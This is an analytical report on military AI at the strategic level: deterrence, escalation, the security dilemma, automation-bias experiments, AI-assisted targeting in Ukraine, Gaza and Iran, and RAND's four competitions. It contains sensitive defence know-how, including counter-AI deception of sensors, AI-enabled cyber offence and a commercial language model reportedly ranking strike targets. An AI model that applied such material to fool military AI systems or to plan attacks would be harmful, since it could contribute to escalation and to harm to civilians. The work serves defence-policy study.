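# Military AI at the strategic level: what research says about deterrence, escalation and arms competition, and how it informs governments

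## What does research on military AI mean by the strategic level?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop or use. It includes weapons that find their own targets, as well as software that sorts satellite images, predicts when an engine will fail or drafts options for a commander. Most research on military AI concerns whether systems work on the battlefield and whether their use there is lawful. A smaller body of research concerns relations between states, specifically deterrence, escalation and arms competition. Most of its vocabulary comes from Cold War writing about nuclear weapons.

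AI is a loose category. The British Ministry of Defence defines it as a family of general-purpose technologies that let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn those tasks from data. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sorts current and near-term military uses into four groups: intelligence collection and analysis; decision support; AI inside weapons, possibly including nuclear forces and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3, the systems that warn of attack, support the decision and carry the order); and cyber operations. A fifth group could be administrative work, such as logistics, procurement and personnel management. Lonergan draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that AI is more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon. Its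 effects depend on what it is built into, so a question like "does AI weaken deterrence?" has no single answer.

### Three levels of war

Military writers divide war into levels. The tactical level covers single engagements, units and weapons. The operational level covers campaigns, which link engagements to war aims. At the strategic level, states set those aims, threaten, bargain, go to war and end wars.

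Tactical and operational success does not guarantee strategic success. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study of escalation for the US Air Force, examines wars in which states fought irregular forces. The states often won impressive tactical victories and met a range of operational objectives, but they rarely managed to use their strength in ways that served their strategic objectives. A small tactical choice can also have a strategic meaning that the side making it does not notice. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to strike an air-defence target in western Bosnia purely because the missiles suited the job. They were the first cruise missiles used in the conflict, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw them as a major escalation.

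### Deterrence and escalation

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic account, as summarised by Lonergan, it requires a credible threat and an assurance. The opponent has to understand the threat, care about what it puts at risk and believe that the other side would carry it out. The opponent also has to believe that it will be spared if it holds back, because otherwise it has no reason to do so.

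Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as the United States implicitly did when it warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the first Gulf War. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance through missile defences good enough that an attack would achieve little. Denial overlaps with defence, and in *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) set out to join deterrence and defence in one theory after strategists had long kept them apart. Morgan and colleagues consider punishment less reliable than denial in a limited war, because an enemy with more at stake will endure more harm and may doubt that the threatening state would accept the consequences of carrying out its threat. They recommend backing threats with visible means of denial.

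Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. More violence counts as escalation only if at least one side believes the conflict has changed in kind. Thresholds for escalation therefore depend on each side's perception, and two sides can draw them in different places.

*Deliberate escalation* means crossing a threshold on purpose. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy, which brought the United States into the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

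*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. The Tomahawk strike is a minor case. A much more serious one came in 1950, when United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China intervened, and two more years of war followed. Historians assumed for decades that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing, but later work in Chinese records places the threshold at the 38th parallel, far to the south.

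*Accidental escalation* starts with an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a navigation error, though the steps that follow are often deliberate. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

These distinctions matter in practice because each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. A state can try to deter deliberate escalation, but it cannot deter inadvertent escalation, because the other side does not know that it is escalating. The state can instead make its thresholds clear, which governments dislike doing when it means admitting a weakness. Reliable equipment, training and strict rules of engagement help prevent accidents. Morgan and colleagues warn that these remedies can work against each other. Measures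 that deter an enemy may raise the odds of an accident. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notifications, lower the risk of misreading but may suggest to an aggressive opponent that the other side is afraid to fight.

### The security dilemma and the pressure to strike first

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of how states can slide towards war even when none of them wants it. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

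Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. He splits the balance into two questions that people often treat as one.

One side of the balance, which governs arms races, is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Invented figures can illustrate Jervis's reasoning. Suppose the state must spend fifty cents. If a rival adds $100 million of forces, the state restores its safety with $50 million, the rival answers with $25 million, and the sequence dies out after adding $200 million in all. If the state must instead spend $1.50, and the rival responds in the same proportion, the steps run $100 million, $150 million, $225 million, and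 keep growing.

The other question is whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to attack or to wait and absorb the blow. If attacking is better, each side has a reason to move first and knows that the other does too, which Jervis calls the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In 1914 the continental powers believed that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation. This belief pushed governments towards war, although the trenches soon showed it was wrong. Their navies were under no such pressure to strike first. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns would defeat a sudden naval assault, so each side prepared to defend at sea.

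Nuclear strategists used these ideas to judge weapons. Crisis stability exists when neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to strike first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability exists when neither has a reason to build up its forces out of the same fear. James Acton, a scholar of nuclear policy, sees the two as one worry on different timescales, minutes or days in a crisis and years in an arms race. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, eases that worry on both timescales. Missiles on hidden submarines provide this capability and also give leaders time, because a force that will survive an attack does not have to be fired at once. New nuclear powers usually lack such forces and face what Morgan and colleagues call "use-or-lose" pressure. Schelling concluded in 1958 that the dangerous weapons are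 the ones that can destroy the other side's means of retaliation, because they encourage haste.

"Strategic stability" in its narrow sense means crisis stability and arms-race stability together. Diplomats also use the phrase more broadly to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers or, more broadly still, any international situation that does not favour war. American officials mostly keep to the narrow sense, Russian officials move among all three, and Chinese officials have at times denied that the term applies to their country. Two delegations can therefore both endorse strategic stability while agreeing on very little. The narrow sense is more useful for research because it refers to particular incentives that researchers can look for. The same reasoning applies to conventional forces, as 1914 shows.

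### One system, four questions

A hypothetical headquarters takes six hours to choose forty targets. With a decision-support system, software that analyses information or proposes options while a human formally decides, it takes twelve minutes.

A researcher studying the tactical level would check whether the software has classified the forty objects correctly and whether the army may lawfully attack them. The researcher would also look at the officer who approves the list, who now has eighteen seconds for each target.

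At the operational level, the question is whether the campaign goes faster, and it may not. If the army has aircraft for only ten strikes a day, finishing the target list sooner changes little, because the strikes are then delayed by a lack of aircraft instead of by planning.

A strategic researcher starts with the opponent. Suppose the opponent protects its missile launchers by moving them every three hours. This works when planning a strike takes six hours, because each launcher has left before the target list is finished, but if planning takes only twelve minutes, a launcher is in danger wherever it stops. If the opponent's commanders come to think they could lose most of their missiles in the first hour of a war, then in a crisis waiting looks riskier than firing. They might strike first, or they might scatter the launchers and give junior officers authority to fire, which makes an accident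 more likely. The opponent could react this way even if the software works poorly, as long as it believes the software works well. The headquarters may have bought the system to repel an invasion, but that does little to reduce these risks, because the same program picks targets for an attack.

Lonergan argues that speed can make a threat of punishment more credible, because the opponent has little chance of thwarting it, but that it can also undermine reassurance, because nobody may be able to halt a punishment that arrives so fast. Which effect is stronger depends on what the opponent knows about the system, how well its forces would survive and what else it could do, none of which can be learned by testing the software.

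An evaluator in civilian AI safety would ask a different question. This field works to prevent harm from AI systems, chiefly general-purpose ones, developed outside the military. If the targeting software runs on a commercial language model, the evaluator would test the model's reliability by checking whether it gives the same answer to a reworded question, invents facts or departs from its instructions. A good result is welcome but doesn't make the launchers any safer, and a more dependable model may even frighten the opponent more. Failures can still have strategic effects. If the software wrongly selected an early-warning radar as a target, the error could set off accidental escalation between nuclear powers.

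### The complaint about neglect

The strategic question in this example gets too little attention, according to Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a one-month review by the research institute RAND Europe for the British defence and foreign ministries. They argue that much of the defence debate concentrates on two extremes. One is lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners and newspapers call "killer robots", and the ethical and legal problems they raise. The other is threats to human survival, either from artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) with goals hostile to ours or from AI combined with nuclear or biological weapons. They consider both subjects important, but think this focus leaves too little work on the strategic level, on opportunities as well as risks, and on the indirect effects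 that may turn out largest in the long run.

The claim that research neglects the strategic level is a judgement. Black and colleagues support it with interviews and a few citations, but do not count how many studies address each level. It also fits poorly with their own finding, in discussing existential risks, that most writing on AI and weapons of mass destruction deals with nuclear escalation and bioweapons, since nuclear escalation is itself a strategic subject. The neglected area is probably narrower than the whole strategic level, consisting mainly of conventional deterrence, crises well short of nuclear war, and the slow effects of mundane software on what states think they can get away with.

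*Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) still describes a narrow focus on tactical uses and autonomous weapons as typical, but Black was also lead author of the 2024 review, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Lonergan, writing separately, sees a new wave of deterrence theory forming around cyberspace and AI and asks scholars to test the field's assumptions more systematically, which suggests a young field with more propositions than results.

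Three questions follow. How does military AI affect deterrence, escalation and arms competition? How does research on those effects relate to battlefield studies and civilian AI safety, where there is more evidence about the systems themselves? How can governments use the answers when so many are uncertain?

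## How do battlefield studies differ from strategic ones, and how do battlefield effects add up?

Battlefield researchers can test targeting software on thousands of labelled images, review its legality before an army fields it and watch officers use it. Strategic researchers have less evidence, because the exchanges between states that they study are rare and cannot be repeated. For example, nobody can rerun the 2026 Iran war without the United States' targeting software to find out what the software changed.

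| | Battlefield studies | Strategic studies |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | An operator, weapon, unit or strike | A relationship between two or more states |
| Outcome measured | Accuracy, speed, losses, compliance with the law | Deterrence, escalation, arms build-ups, success in reaching war aims |
| Usual methods | Technical tests, experiments, legal review, field observation | Historical cases, formal models, interviews, scenarios, wargames |
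| Usable evidence | Repeated trials, though armed forces keep many results secret | A few wars and crises, all different, plus expert judgement |

Strategic outcomes can also be hard to observe, because when deterrence works there is no attack, and a researcher cannot easily tell an opponent that backed down from one that never meant to attack. Strategic studies therefore rely heavily on expert judgement. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study made with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, drew on a review of technology trends, expert interviews, an off-the-record workshop in Washington and scenarios. It concluded that escalation will continue to depend on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, rather than on whether a weapon uses AI. That is plausible, but it rests partly on what workshop participants thought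 states would do. Such a workshop can suggest how a war might spread, but it can't show how likely that is.

The battlefield evidence has gaps too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?*, which presents what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, came out only in 2026. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, describes autonomous targeting and decision-support tools as relatively well understood at the tactical level, which is generous, at least about the people who use them.

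### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a system's advice despite evidence that the advice is good. Both can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents and three deaths in 2003, in an organisation that habitually left the automatic settings on. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

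To measure these tendencies, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022. Respondents used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with some features hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds an adviser then offered a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

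Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most, and the results fit. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle of the range, and 16 per cent among those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

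Changing an answer does not in itself show bias, however, since the advice was often right. The respondents also had good reason to take advice, because they did barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice.

Kahn and colleagues dealt with the first problem by separating good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates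 were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret because it may include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. The researchers analysed 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice (236 cadets × five rounds × a four-in-nine chance, or about 524).

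The result on wrong advice is encouraging for armies, but it does not show that military training explains it. The cadets were volunteers, did much better on the practice task (77 per cent correct against 52), and took part three years after the public, when chatbots were in wide use. The experiment could not detect failures to act when a system gives no prompt. A cadet looking at one aircraft for ten seconds is also in a very different position from an officer approving the four-hundredth strike of the day. Kahn and colleagues add that individual judgement will not help much if an army's procedures direct people to trust software more than it deserves.

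The two experiments are even further removed from strategic decisions. Horowitz and Kahn point out that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and no one in either experiment had to decide whether to start or end a war.

### AI-supported targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Ukraine uses software such as Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. But in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk given in September 2024 after a visit to Ukraine, Scharre said that people still piloted most drones on both sides remotely and depended on a communications link to do it. Ihor Matviyuk runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious reason to play down their performance. He told Military Times, for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), that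 automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

In Gaza, Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues treat that use as established, but how people used the recommendations is disputed. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike Lavender had proposed. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues consider this probably wrong and attribute the outcomes to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, the commanders who set the rules bear more responsibility than rushed operators, but both accounts rely on journalism about a secret process.

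The best-documented case is the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The United States used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and suggests weapons. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model within Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

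Large-scale use is therefore clear, but its benefits are harder to establish. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax. In a clip played on Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer said one person had handled twice as many targets in two weeks as 50 to 100 people had in six months for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those figures imply a gain of more than a thousandfold, yet he then claimed that the software made American personnel 50 times more productive than the adversary. His claims are a sales pitch, and a somewhat firmer comparison comes from before the Iran war, when an American corps with twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than two thousand.

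On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, over 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had based the coordinates on outdated intelligence, and former officials blamed stale data that people had entered into Maven. More than 120 members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. A month into the war, the Pentagon was still investigating, so an AI error remains an allegation.

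Evidence that the software spares civilians is also lacking. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) studied the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction. This counts against the claim that AI targeting reliably reduces harm, but it does not prove that the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed at the same time.

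### From battlefield effects to strategic ones

The clearest battlefield effect is that staffs can prepare targets faster. The Iran campaign involved a great many strikes in a short time, but how much of that pace came from Maven is unknown, because there was no comparable campaign without it. One can infer that faster strikes also have a strategic effect, because they leave leaders on the other side less time to understand what is happening, consult each other and offer terms. The first day's strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, which certainly mattered strategically, but O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Khamenei's son replaced him and the war went on.

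Leaders may also choose force where they would once have bargained if they believe that AI will bring a quick victory with few losses. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory and that the Iran war had surprised them. This is an informed outsider's inference, since he was not describing discussions he had attended. To show that AI influenced the decision, researchers would need records of what the president and his advisers expected beforehand and what part AI played in those expectations. Leaders misjudge wars without AI too. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security and the risk of war* suggests that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022 expecting something nearly as easy as his seizure of Crimea in 2014, and warns that a partial advantage in AI will not make future wars quick or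 predictable.

Cheap mass, meaning large numbers of weapons that an army can afford to lose, is easy to observe in Ukraine. LB.ua's *Як аналітики RAND бачать можливу війну між НАТО і РФ* (2025), a Ukrainian news summary of a RAND study, describes air defences that kept Russian aircraft from controlling the sky but struggled against numerous cheap attack drones. Surveillance drones and precise artillery also made it dangerous to gather troops, so large offensives became harder. Cheap, replaceable weapons helped both sides keep fighting. Remote pilots produced many of these campaign effects without much AI. Researchers can still only infer whether greater autonomy will make states more cautious about attacking or simply make wars longer.

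Scale matters for errors in two ways. First, more targets mean more mistakes. If a hypothetical 1 per cent of 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 wrong targets, and a faster campaign would reach that number sooner. Real error rates are hard to find. Military Times cites Defense Department data that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, but a recognition error becomes a wrong strike only if nobody catches it. Second, and more seriously, a hundred headquarters using the same model or the same outdated database may all make the same mistake, whereas human analysts working separately tend to make different ones. Better software doesn't entirely solve this. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking.

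Single errors have had political consequences, as at Minab, but there is no recorded case of a series of identical AI errors changing the course of a war.

There is some evidence that digital military tools spread to weaker actors. Ukraine, with a smaller army than Russia's, fielded its own decision-support software and used civilian phone apps to gather intelligence and direct fire. But Ukraine is a large industrial country with powerful friends, and a RAND study summarised by LB.ua concludes that neither side could have fought for long without outside support. It is therefore much less certain that these tools now allow weaker actors to defeat stronger ones, particularly when the weaker actor is an armed group without such support.

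### RAND's four competitions

In January 2026, Burdette and six RAND colleagues made a more systematic attempt to link individual devices to warfare as a whole. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) divides military affairs into four contests and considers how AI might shift the balance in each. The researchers call their assessment preliminary. Homeland Security Newswire reproduces the key findings under the same title.

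*Quantity against quality.* As uncrewed systems become cheaper and more capable, the authors expect large numbers of them to gain a cost advantage over small numbers of excellent weapons for some purposes. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, their analysis uses a model dating back to the First World War, in which a swarm of 950 cheap drones beats a better but smaller force. The description fits the equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. In Lanchester's model each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing and how effective each of them is:

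dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here A and B are the number of units on each side, and a and b are the effectiveness of one unit. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so a side's strength is the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If one aircraft costs as much as three drones, 100 aircraft cost as much as 300 drones, and each aircraft must be nine times as effective as a drone for the two forces to draw.

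This result depends on every unit being able to fire at every enemy. If the fighting consists of separate duels, being three times as effective is enough. Short-range drones may also not reach the battle. The authors therefore expect expensive systems to keep important roles.

AI helps armies find things by quickly combining data from many sensors. The authors nevertheless expect hiding to remain possible, because the other side can also use AI to organise elaborate deceptions. A 2019 essay in War on the Rocks made a similar case and proposed "fog of war machines" that plan deception automatically. It also described how an army could add fake-looking traces to its genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy would have no clean examples from which to learn to tell real traffic from fake.

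*Centralised against decentralised command.* Here the authors favour mission command, a hybrid in which a senior commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. AI can support central control by helping a headquarters digest reports from a whole front, but it can also support local control by giving a small unit analysis that once required a large staff. The war in Ukraine offers some support for the hybrid. Central control needs working communications, which an enemy will try to jam, and the RAND study of that war found that a highly visible front pushed armies towards decentralised decisions.

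Cyber attackers currently have a structural advantage because defenders struggle with the scale and speed of the task. The authors expect AI to ease those problems and make military networks more resilient in the long term, although some attacks will always get through.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, also published by RAND, is more worried about the offence. He argues that cyber weapons have almost always been tactical because attackers could not predict their effects well, had to work within complex secrecy rules and had too few experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. AI agents that pursue goals with some independence could ease the shortage of experts in particular. The two forecasts are compatible if military networks become harder to attack while poorly defended civilian systems become easier to attack. We can therefore infer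 little about relations between states from the claim that AI helps cyber defence.

The four competitions help link battlefield effects to strategic ones, but they apply mainly at the operational level. They help predict which kind of force would win a campaign, but not whether a government would start the war or how its opponent would respond. The paper's recommendations have the same scope. They call for the American military to invest in mass and deception and to plan for adversaries who adapt.

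### Why the gains may not add up

That advice about adaptation also applies to research, because a test measures how a system performs against today's opponent, and a successful system gives that opponent a reason to change. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese training in "counter-AI warfare", in which troops learn to alter how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed false data into an enemy's systems and overload its computers with noise.

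An invented example shows how such measures can cancel a gain completely. An attacker has 100 missiles, each of which destroys whatever it is fired at, and the defender has 100 mobile launchers. At first the attacker can find only 20 launchers, so it destroys 20. New software raises the share it finds to 60 per cent, so it could now destroy 60. The defender then builds four convincing decoys for every launcher. The software still finds 60 per cent of the 500 objects, or 300, but only 60 of those are real. The attacker cannot tell which, so its 100 missiles destroy 20 launchers on average, the same number as before the software. In a detection test, the software would still triple the share of launchers found. Which side benefits overall also depends on what the defender's 400 decoys cost.

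Battlefield successes can fail to add up to victory because the opponent refuses to give in, even if it has no clever countermeasure. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war had largely done what their designers intended. O'Connor puts the number of targets struck in the first month at 13,000. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Hitting more targets would have led to victory only if Iran's leaders had valued what they were losing more than what they were fighting for, and Maven could not measure whether they did.

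Some effects do not cancel out when both sides improve equally. If two rivals both learn to plan strikes in minutes instead of hours, neither gains an advantage, but both have less warning of an attack.

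## Does military AI make deterrence stronger or weaker?

Military AI can do either, and a simple calculation helps to show why. Suppose a state is considering an attack. Let G be what it would gain if the attack succeeded, d the chance that the other side's defences deny it that gain, p the chance that the other side retaliates, and C what the retaliation would cost the attacker. If the state weighs only these four things, it will hold back when

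p × C > (1 − d) × G

The left side is the expected harm from punishment, and the right side is the gain the attacker can expect after allowing for the defences. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an article on nuclear deterrence, uses similar terms and explains that deterrence can fail when the two opponents disagree about how severe or how likely punishment would be.

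In an invented example with p = 0.3, C = 40, d = 0.2 and G = 12, the expected cost of attacking is 12 and the expected gain is 9.6, so the state does not attack. If the state comes to think that nobody could be sure who was responsible, p might fall to 0.2. The expected cost would then drop to 8, and the attack would look worthwhile. The defender could respond by improving its defences until d reaches 0.4, which would lower the expected gain to 7.2 and restore deterrence. AI might cause both changes at once, so even if it makes attackers harder to identify, it may not weaken deterrence overall.

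All four quantities are the attacker's beliefs, which may be wrong. The formula also assumes that a state which holds back will come to no harm. Lonergan's point about reassurance shows why that matters. Let r be the chance that the state suffers the same blow even if it does not attack. Only the extra risk that comes from attacking can then deter it, and the condition becomes

(p − r) × C > (1 − d) × G

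In the first example, an r of 0.1 reduces the left side from 12 to 8, and deterrence fails although the threat is as strong as before.

### Six parts of deterrence

Black and colleagues name six elements of classical deterrence theory that AI may affect. Their figure lists both helpful and worrying effects for some elements but only worrying effects for others, although their text and Lonergan's essay also contain arguments for helpful effects.

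| Element | Term it affects | How AI could strengthen deterrence | How AI could weaken deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposing costs | C | Retaliation becomes more precise and more lethal | Uncrewed weapons put fewer of the attacker's own people at risk |
| Denying gains | d | Missile defence improves and power grids recover faster | Defences that run on software give an attacker more to hack |
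| Credibility | p | An automated response might survive the loss of a country's leaders | Opponents may doubt that the response would come |
| Attribution | p | Better sensors and analysis help to identify the attacker | Fake evidence and claims of malfunction hide responsibility |
| Persuasion of intent | p and r | Governments understand better how opposing leaders think | Outsiders cannot tell how much software shapes a rival's decisions |
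| Beliefs about offensive advantage | d and r | AI-assisted deception makes a disarming strike look unreliable | Leaders who think AI favours the attacker feel pressed to strike first |

Software that improves missile defence can make a state harder to attack, by raising d, but also harder to deter, by reducing the damage it would suffer in return if it attacked first. If better missile defence cut C from 40 to 30 in the first example, the expected cost would fall to 9 and deterrence would fail. Restoring a power grid faster is less provocative, since it does little to help an attack.

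A false belief that attackers have the advantage can be as dangerous as a true one, as in 1914. Black and colleagues warn that leaders may overrate AI systems that have had a lot of publicity and little testing. Lonergan cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who thinks AI-assisted deception could instead preserve nuclear deterrence, because a state could never be confident of finding all of an opponent's nuclear weapons.

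### Warning, attribution and recovery

Those who expect AI to strengthen deterrence often begin with its ability to give earlier warning of an attack. Earlier warning gives the defender time to reinforce a border or move its aircraft, which raises d and removes the benefit of surprise. Black and colleagues also think AI could help model how a rival's leaders make decisions. Lonergan agrees that better information should help, because deterrence often fails when one side misjudges the other, but only if the software is reliable and its data are not badly biased.

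Such software is hard to apply to nuclear crises. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that governments have disclosed only some of their close calls, so a model would learn from an incomplete record and its users might not notice the gaps. If both sides have faster warning, a leader who does not know how far the opponent has automated its decisions may act hastily for fear of being too late. False alarms are another danger in nuclear forces.

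The arguments about attribution are more evenly matched. In the formula, p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that it then retaliates. If these are 0.75 and 0.4, p is 0.3. If the chance of identification falls to 0.5, p falls to 0.2, the level at which deterrence failed in the example above.

AI gives attackers new excuses, since a state whose drone hits a pipeline could blame a malfunction, a biased algorithm or sabotage by someone else. The Atlantic Council study adds that victims may struggle to tell foreign interference with their AI systems from ordinary failure, because complex systems also fail by themselves. But AI can also search commercial satellite images and other open data for evidence that a government can publish without exposing its spies. Black and colleagues note that in 2022 Britain and the United States used declassified and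 open-source intelligence to expose planned Russian "false flag" attacks in Ukraine, staged to look like the other side's work. This may have deprived Russia of a pretext, but it did not prevent the invasion. A victim also has to convince its allies, and members of a divided alliance may find it convenient to accept the attacker's excuse.

Zatsepina reviews a longer list of possible benefits, including simulators that train leaders for crises and tools that check compliance with arms control treaties. She argues that all of them depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. Her argument is persuasive for treaty verification but much less so for a training simulator or a more resilient communications network, which a state can build without its opponent's trust. She concludes that the evidence points towards instability, but describes her article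 as conceptual and acknowledges that there is little data.

*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* goes further and argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. But it also calls the whole discussion largely speculative, which makes that claim hard to support. Most of the effects it describes, such as shorter decision times and more misperception, change what leaders believe about p, C, d and G, but leaders still have to weigh them. The theory would need deeper revision if machines did the weighing, a possibility that Black and colleagues also raise.

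### The problem of signalling

A capability can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. During the Cold War, analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs, but software cannot be counted this way. Someone watching a drone from a distance cannot tell whether a person approves each shot, supervises and can step in, or has no part in the decision. Black and colleagues add that even if an observer worked this out, a software update could change the answer without changing how the drone looks. They see the same difficulty with command systems.

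Threats that rely on military AI are harder to believe when outsiders cannot check how good the AI is. A state without excellent AI can then claim to have it, so an opponent learns little from the claim. Lonergan notes that states usually make threats credible with costly signals of capability and resolve, but that AI is hard to demonstrate because it is opaque and states have an incentive to keep it secret.

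Promises have the same weakness. A government may say that a human will always approve the use of force, but its rivals cannot verify this. Such doubts raise r in the formula and make some rules hard to enforce. If a state threatened to retaliate for any attack by a weapon acting without human approval, it often could not tell whether its opponent had broken the rule. Lonergan suggests that deterring particular uses of AI in particular situations may be more feasible than deterring military AI in general, as great powers have found with cyberattacks. Threatening a rival's AI development is a separate strategy, which belongs to the debate about arms races.

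States also send signals unintentionally. According to Black and colleagues, public writing in the United States, China and Russia often warns that the author's own country is falling behind, while boasts meant for a domestic audience cause alarm abroad. Each country sometimes believes the others' exaggerated claims. Intelligence agencies should be harder to mislead, but they also have difficulty inspecting the software.

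Disclosing a defence can deter an attacker, but it also helps the attacker prepare. In the example with p = 0.2, C = 40 and G = 12, deterrence requires d to be above one-third. Suppose the defender has secretly raised d to 0.4 with software that recognises incoming drones, but the attacker still believes that d is 0.2. The attacker goes ahead, so deterrence has failed even if the defence performs well. If the defender reveals the software, the attacker raises its estimate to 0.4 and holds back, but it also learns what it has to defeat. If its engineers then find a way to bring d down to 0.3, the expected gain rises to 8.4 against an expected cost of 8. Deterrence fails again, and the defender has lost an advantage it could have used in a war.

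Disclosure benefits the defender if d stays above one-third after the attacker has adapted, or if the defender can update its software faster than the attacker can find new ways to defeat it. A defender might also publish the results of a test and keep the method secret, although an opponent may not trust a test that it did not see. Black and colleagues observe that rivals quickly copy AI built on commercial technology, whereas specialised military algorithms stay classified and may give a longer advantage. The systems that keep their advantage longest are therefore also the hardest to use as a visible deterrent.

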